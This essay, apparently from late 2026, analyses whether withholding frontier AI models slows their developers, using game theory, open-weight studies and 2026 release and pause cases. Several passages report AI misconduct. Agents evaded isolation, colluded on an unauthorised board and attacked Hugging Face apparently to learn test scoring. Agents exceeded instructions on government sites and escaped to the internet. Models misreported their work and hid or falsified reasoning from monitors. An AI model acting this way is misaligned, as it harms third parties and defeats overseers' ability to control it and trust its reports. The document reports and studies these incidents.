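The results for a 55% share and for three firms come from putting those values into Qi's formulas. They illustrate two of the preprint's main conclusions, that firms release earlier when the reward for being first is larger and when they have more competitors. In this model, society would do best if the firms waited until 2.64, because better-developed systems cause less harm.

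Qi's conclusion that both firms release at 0.38 doesn't follow from the game's payoffs. Two firms that release together at 0.38 earn 0.153 each, and either could earn 0.215 by waiting. The payoffs suggest one early release and one much later one, which is what Qi finds when one firm develops faster than the other. The game therefore doesn't explain the cluster of new models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2025, which Qi cites as support.

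Qi's preprint argues that if a regulator made firms wait for a fixed period between announcing a finished model and releasing it, with no improvements allowed in between, they would announce earlier and the public would get a worse model on the same date. But the wait reduces the profits from going first and from going second by the same proportion, so the two are still equal at 0.38. By the preprint's own equations, firms would announce the same model at the same time and release it later. Two of Qi's other proposals are better supported. Firms gain nothing by rushing if a regulator enforces a minimum quality, or if each can credibly promise to wait.

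Early release in this game depends mainly on the assumption that the order of release alone determines market share. A firm that releases at 32% quality keeps 70% of the market even after its rival releases a model at 91%. Real customers seem more willing to switch, since Anthropic's customers move quickly to its new models. A first-mover share closer to half would considerably weaken the race to release.

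The game also leaves out feedback data, because quality depends on "development time alone". Each firm releases only once, so neither can use customers' money or complaints to improve a second model. Including these benefits would give firms more reason to release early. But an unreleased model has no use in the game, and letting firms use it for their own research would give them a reason to wait.

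In the game, a developer benefits from waiting only because its model keeps improving. A finished model doesn't improve while it is withheld, so the developer's best move would be to release it at once. The game also can't represent a model that is dangerous because it is so capable, since harm in the game always falls as quality rises.

### What owners gain from publishing their weights

Developers who give their weights away provide some of the missing evidence on how outside users affect the next model. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness on criteria such as its licence and what its owner disclosed about training data, then counted how many developers built on it through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

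Openness can bring an owner immediate benefits, such as customers for its cloud services, but it also helps competitors. Jamison and Yu estimate that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs. In their account, long-term benefits make up the difference. Outside developers find faults, publish training data and work out ways to adapt the model, and the owner uses this to improve the next one. Leaving out fixed differences between owners, their estimate is:

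next model's quality = 0.51 × current quality + 0.0005 × outside developers + 0.034 × ln(next model's size)

Quality is a benchmark score between 0 and 1, and the average in the data was about 0.25. Compared with that average, the gain of 0.05 associated with a hundred more outside developers is substantial. But the average model had only about 24 outside developers, which corresponds to a gain of roughly 0.012. The estimate comes from 62 pairs of successive models and is only weakly significant. An owner's most popular models may also have had better successors for other reasons.

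The long-term benefit is also an inference from the owners' behaviour. Jamison and Yu assume that owners choose the most profitable degree of openness, and attribute whatever short-term income can't explain to future gains. This shows what owners would have to expect to justify their choices, but not whether the expectation is correct.

The results don't transfer easily to OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models. Jamison and Yu studied only openly published models, while a company that sells access keeps its weights private, earns money from each request and can see how customers use the model. Even among open models, the advantage of openness in attracting outside developers shrinks as quality rises. Above a quality score of about 0.43, greater openness is associated with fewer outside developers, and the best model they studied scored 0.575. One possible reason is that few outsiders have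 enough computing power to adapt the largest models.

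## What happened when developers held models back

In most of the cases from 2026, developers limited access to a model rather than selling it to everyone or withholding it entirely. The forms of access differ in how much the developer still earns, how much it learns from users and how much it reveals to rivals.

| Form of access | Example | Feedback data | Revenue | What rivals can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
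| Selected partners only | Claude Mythos Preview | Little, since business terms normally exclude training | Small, unless partners pay very high prices | Little |
| Staged rollout | GPT-5.6 Sol | Little at first, then the usual amount | Late, and some may never come | Little at first, then as much as from any release |
| Same model with stronger safeguards | Claude Fable 5, sold alongside the restricted Mythos 5 | Nearly all, except on blocked subjects | Nearly all | Nearly all, except on blocked subjects |
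| Weaker related model | GPT-6.1 Sol, sold after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Plenty, but about the weaker model | A good part, at lower prices | Only what the weaker model can do |
| Products without direct access to the model | A tax program that fills in returns | Detailed, but only on the tasks it covers | Depends on the product | Little |

These entries are rough judgements based on how each form works. A developer loses least from stronger safeguards, because nearly everyone can still use the model for nearly everything. The losses are concentrated in a few fields. For instance, OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards on its newest models also restrict some legitimate security research, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026).

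Feedback on a weaker model can also help improve the stronger one. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the company trained those two cheaper models with methods similar to GPT-6 Astra's, so complaints about them probably apply to Astra too.

### GPT-4 and the first Claude

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of testing and adjusting its behaviour. In the meantime it launched ChatGPT with an older model. It later said that lessons from ChatGPT had helped it adjust GPT-4, so it was getting useful feedback from users even while it withheld the newer model.

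Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. By the time it began selling Claude, in March 2023, ChatGPT had become the best-known chatbot in the world. Anthropic may well have lost customers because of the delay, but its models weren't behind for long. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index for a time, according to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI of 375 model releases.

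### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. The company had warned that the model was good at finding software flaws, which hackers could exploit (AP, 2026). Anthropic's own staff kept using it.

About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's product heads, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

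Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, although the public could buy a model of Mythos Preview's class for only a few days of the second quarter. Sales might have grown even faster if Mythos Preview had been on the market, but customers were evidently willing to spend much more on the older models.

Anthropic's temporary restriction has become a lasting division between a widely available model and a restricted one. When it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, it put Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity or biomedical work have to apply through a verification programme, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic therefore gets revenue and feedback from a model closely related to the restricted one, and loses them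 mainly in the two fields where it considers the restricted model most dangerous.

### The government's intervention in June

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic began selling Fable 5, the US government cited national security and ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and TechCentral reported that Fable 5 was likely to return soon.

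On the same day, 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it offered the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with officials. OpenAI expected to give others access within weeks. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

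Some people in the industry expected these restrictions to slow American developers down. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argued in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* that AI had progressed rapidly because competing developers pushed each other to improve with each release. If he is right, withholding a model also gives rivals less reason to improve, so everyone may progress a little more slowly. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, expected investors to value AI companies less if the government could delay their best products.

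Neither prediction has clearly come true. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models between 9 and 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and Anthropic sold its shares that month at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. But the restrictions were short, so investors and rivals may have treated them as a temporary problem.

Axios also reported that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity in two evaluations. If so, withholding Fable 5 gave little protection. But Epoch AI later estimated that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which suggests that the restrictions could still have denied attackers capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere.

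GPT-5.6 became a popular ChatGPT model. When OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 23 December, some subscribers threatened to cancel, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026). OpenAI said that retiring old models frees computing power for its more capable ones. A developer that withholds its newest model has to keep selling its older ones for longer, so it uses some of the chips it saves to serve them.

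### GPT-6 Astra without its cyber skills

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted internal work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities and promised to slow its development until the safeguards were ready. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing development of one of its models over cyber risks. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

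In the end OpenAI sold the public a version of the model that refuses advanced cyber requests. In November it offered a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved security customers. GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Restricting these skills probably reduces OpenAI's revenue more than its training signal, because security tasks often have verifiable rewards, such as whether a patch stops an attack.

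OpenAI also restricted the models that followed. It rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, as critical for cybersecurity and sells them with stricter safeguards. Infobae reports that in late November, members of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems, still had only earlier versions, and that OpenAI had given no date for adding the new ones.

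### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 3.5 Pro

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. According to Bloomberg, the model failed to stay within the scope that users had authorised and wasn't good enough at describing what kind of work it had done. OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 instead of fixing Astra for a later launch.

Customers kept getting new models while OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's list of releases shows that GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September, and the company described it as close to Astra's level at a fifth of the price. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users on 7 October and released GPT-6.1 Terra, a fast model for operating computers, on 26 October. The company therefore kept its revenue and most of its feedback, and missed only reactions to Astra itself.

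OpenAI had no new top model until 17 November, and rivals gained ground in the meantime. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some programming tests, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 62 on that index, against about 57 for GPT-6 Astra, 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 65 for Fable 5.2. GPT-6.1 Astra might have kept OpenAI ahead of Google for those extra days, but nobody outside the company can tell without a public score for it.

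GPT-6.2 Astra was better at difficult tasks but had a problem similar to the poor communication that had helped to stop GPT-6.1. In two of OpenAI's own tests, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than before to fail to report obstacles, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most users' comments on the new model were negative. Users said it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what they wanted. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models pleasant to use.

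The lack of user feedback on GPT-6.1 doesn't seem to explain this. OpenAI had millions of conversations with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol to learn from, and its staff already knew what was wrong with GPT-6.1. The hard part seems to have been fixing the fault, and more complaints wouldn't necessarily have helped. Comments collected by a blogger are also a poor sample of OpenAI's customers.

Google's case is harder to classify. It shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro and moved on to Gemini 4, as United Daily News reported in October, but kept selling its smaller Flash models. If Google gave up on Gemini 3.5 Pro before finishing its training, it cancelled the model rather than withholding it. Either way, Google didn't fall behind for long, since Gemini 4 Carbon overtook GPT-6 Astra in November.

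### Pauses in training

OpenAI also stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026. The first pause came after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their cyber skills. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

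On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for the release of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the start of this hold to July.

OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. Hours earlier, the company had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. In one case, agents collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

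OpenAI spent the pause testing its defences. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some moved between systems and reached the live internet. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

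Four of Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems during security exercises because a testing company had left internet access on by mistake. Anthropic then suspended some cyber tests and some of its riskier training. Separately, it postponed the pretraining of a new advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express.

### Which decisions cost more research time

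Pausing training probably cost both companies more research time than withholding a finished model did.

| Decision | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest planned run |
| OpenAI's September pause | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
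| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of one new model | More than a month |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | General release of that model | About seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it |

An 11-day pause may delay the next model by less than 11 days, because staff can still plan experiments, prepare data or work on smaller models, and some of the security work would have been needed later anyway. After OpenAI restricted Astra internally in August, an increase in computing work on other models offset most of the drop in work on Astra-class models.

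The September pause was more disruptive because it also stopped staff from using the frontier models. In the earlier example, AI that tripled the speed of 40% of a developer's work made its research 1.36 times as fast. If the frontier models had the same effect here, staff would do in 11 days without them what normally takes about eight (11/1.36 ≈ 8.1), so the company would lose about three days even if all other work continued. It would lose less if older models could do much of the same work, and more if researchers had to wait for training runs.

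At a conference in early August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios. No similar slowdown is known to have resulted from the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Diagnosing the fault and preparing a replacement must have taken some staff time, but OpenAI could go on training other models.

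The September pause also overlapped with the shelving of GPT-6.1, so both may have affected the date of GPT-6.2. Unless restarting the work took extra time, the pause can account for at most 11 days of the seven weeks.

### Looking for a slowdown

If withholding a model noticeably slowed its developer, the developer's next model should arrive later than usual or improve less. The dates show no large delay.

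| Developer | New top model for general users | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol (limited access at first) | 26 June | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |

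OpenAI took only six days longer to replace GPT-6 Astra than it had taken to replace GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it shelved one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and paused training in between. If it had released GPT-6.1 Astra in mid-October, its customers would have had a new top model after about six weeks. Because OpenAI shelved it, they went about a month without whatever improvement it offered, but the next model arrived roughly on the usual schedule.

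Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index show a similar pattern. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, or 2.6 points in 69 days. OpenAI gained four points in that time. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that those two models had the top scores on the index in November, so both companies were still in the lead.

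However, the index is too coarse to detect short delays. At 14 points a year, one point corresponds to 26 days of progress, so losing two weeks would lower a developer's score by about half a point. Epoch AI's own tables differ by more than that for GPT-6 Astra, which has 166 in one and 167 in another.

There are also far too few release dates. The four intervals in the table have a standard deviation of about seven days. If that is typical, a study would need roughly 32 intervals with a withheld model and 32 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-day slowdown. Two companies that each release a new top model about five times a year would take more than six years to produce 64 intervals.

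There are larger collections of delayed releases, but they don't test the effect of withholding a model from everyone. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* counts 68 cases between 2018 and May 2026 in which developers released a model late in the European Union or the United Kingdom, or not at all. It attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation, especially data protection rules. In these cases Americans could already use the model, so its developer was earning revenue and collecting feedback from its largest market.

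Other changes in 2026 could easily hide a small effect. If Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in a year, as METR estimated, the company could have lost 5% of its speed by withholding a model and still appeared to be accelerating. Every company in the table also kept selling other models and, except in the training pauses, could still use its best ones internally. These were therefore mild forms of withholding, in which the developer kept most of its income and its models' help with research.

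The index also misses most unreleased models, so it can't show whether OpenAI's best internal model improved faster or more slowly after a release decision. OpenAI's perplexity figures partly fill this gap. They show a steep improvement in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. Mowshowitz points out that the improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 was very large and the next internal model is better still.

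That argues against a severe slowdown, at least in pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also used only a small amount of held-out text. A loss of user feedback would be more likely to show up in complaints like those about GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither the index nor perplexity captures such complaints. Epoch AI's staff tested six models, including the two that led the index, on tasks from their own work, and none met the standard they expect of an employee.

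### Why the June restrictions are the best evidence

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a fault, and the same fault could have delayed GPT-6.2 whether or not the company had sold GPT-6.1.

This problem affects the June restrictions less, because the pressure came from outside the companies. Anthropic had already put Fable 5 on sale when the government intervened. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at helping people find and fix software flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it fell below the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI would probably have released the model more widely without the government's request, although it also cited its own uncertainty about the risks as a reason for a phased release.

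Anthropic took 84 days to follow Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, and 69 days to follow that with Fable 5.2. The 15-day difference is close to the length of the suspension's first stage, but it is weak evidence that withholding slowed the company. A two-week difference between intervals isn't unusual, and Anthropic also had to deal with its agents' intrusions that summer and suspended some training.

The 69 days OpenAI took to get to GPT-6 Astra are no better as a test of whether withholding a model slows its developer. The company was already evaluating Astra on 7 August, six weeks after it had restricted GPT-5.6, so much of Astra's training must have been finished or under way in June. Any loss of user feedback would have affected later models more. But by the time GPT-6.2 came out, two training pauses and another withheld model had made the comparison less clear.

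The government also restricted both companies in the same month, so neither can serve as a comparison for separating the effect of the restrictions from that of other events that summer. Officials didn't choose at random either, since they were worried about the most capable models. The June cases make a large, immediate slowdown unlikely, but they can't distinguish a small slowdown from no effect or a slight gain.

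### Models that may never come out

All these restrictions were temporary or partial. In November 2026, Mills reported in Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing more permanent ones. The sources said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Some insiders want to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, while others want to stop training new ones.

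The concern is mainly about control. More capable models are better at reward hacking, and researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people who monitor them. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how common this is.

One proposal would let customers use frontier models only through products for business, science or mathematics, giving outsiders less opportunity to misuse the full model. But Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers warn that testing and using these models inside a company is risky.

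The companies haven't adopted such a policy, and OpenAI recently did the opposite with GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model it has sold to the public that it rates "High" for self-improvement. OpenAI says this rating means the model can speed up AI research about as much as giving every researcher a very capable engineering assistant. Many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues had expected companies to keep such models to themselves.

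OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and gave the delayed pretraining as an example. The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point about internal models, since agents running on unreleased OpenAI models carried it out.
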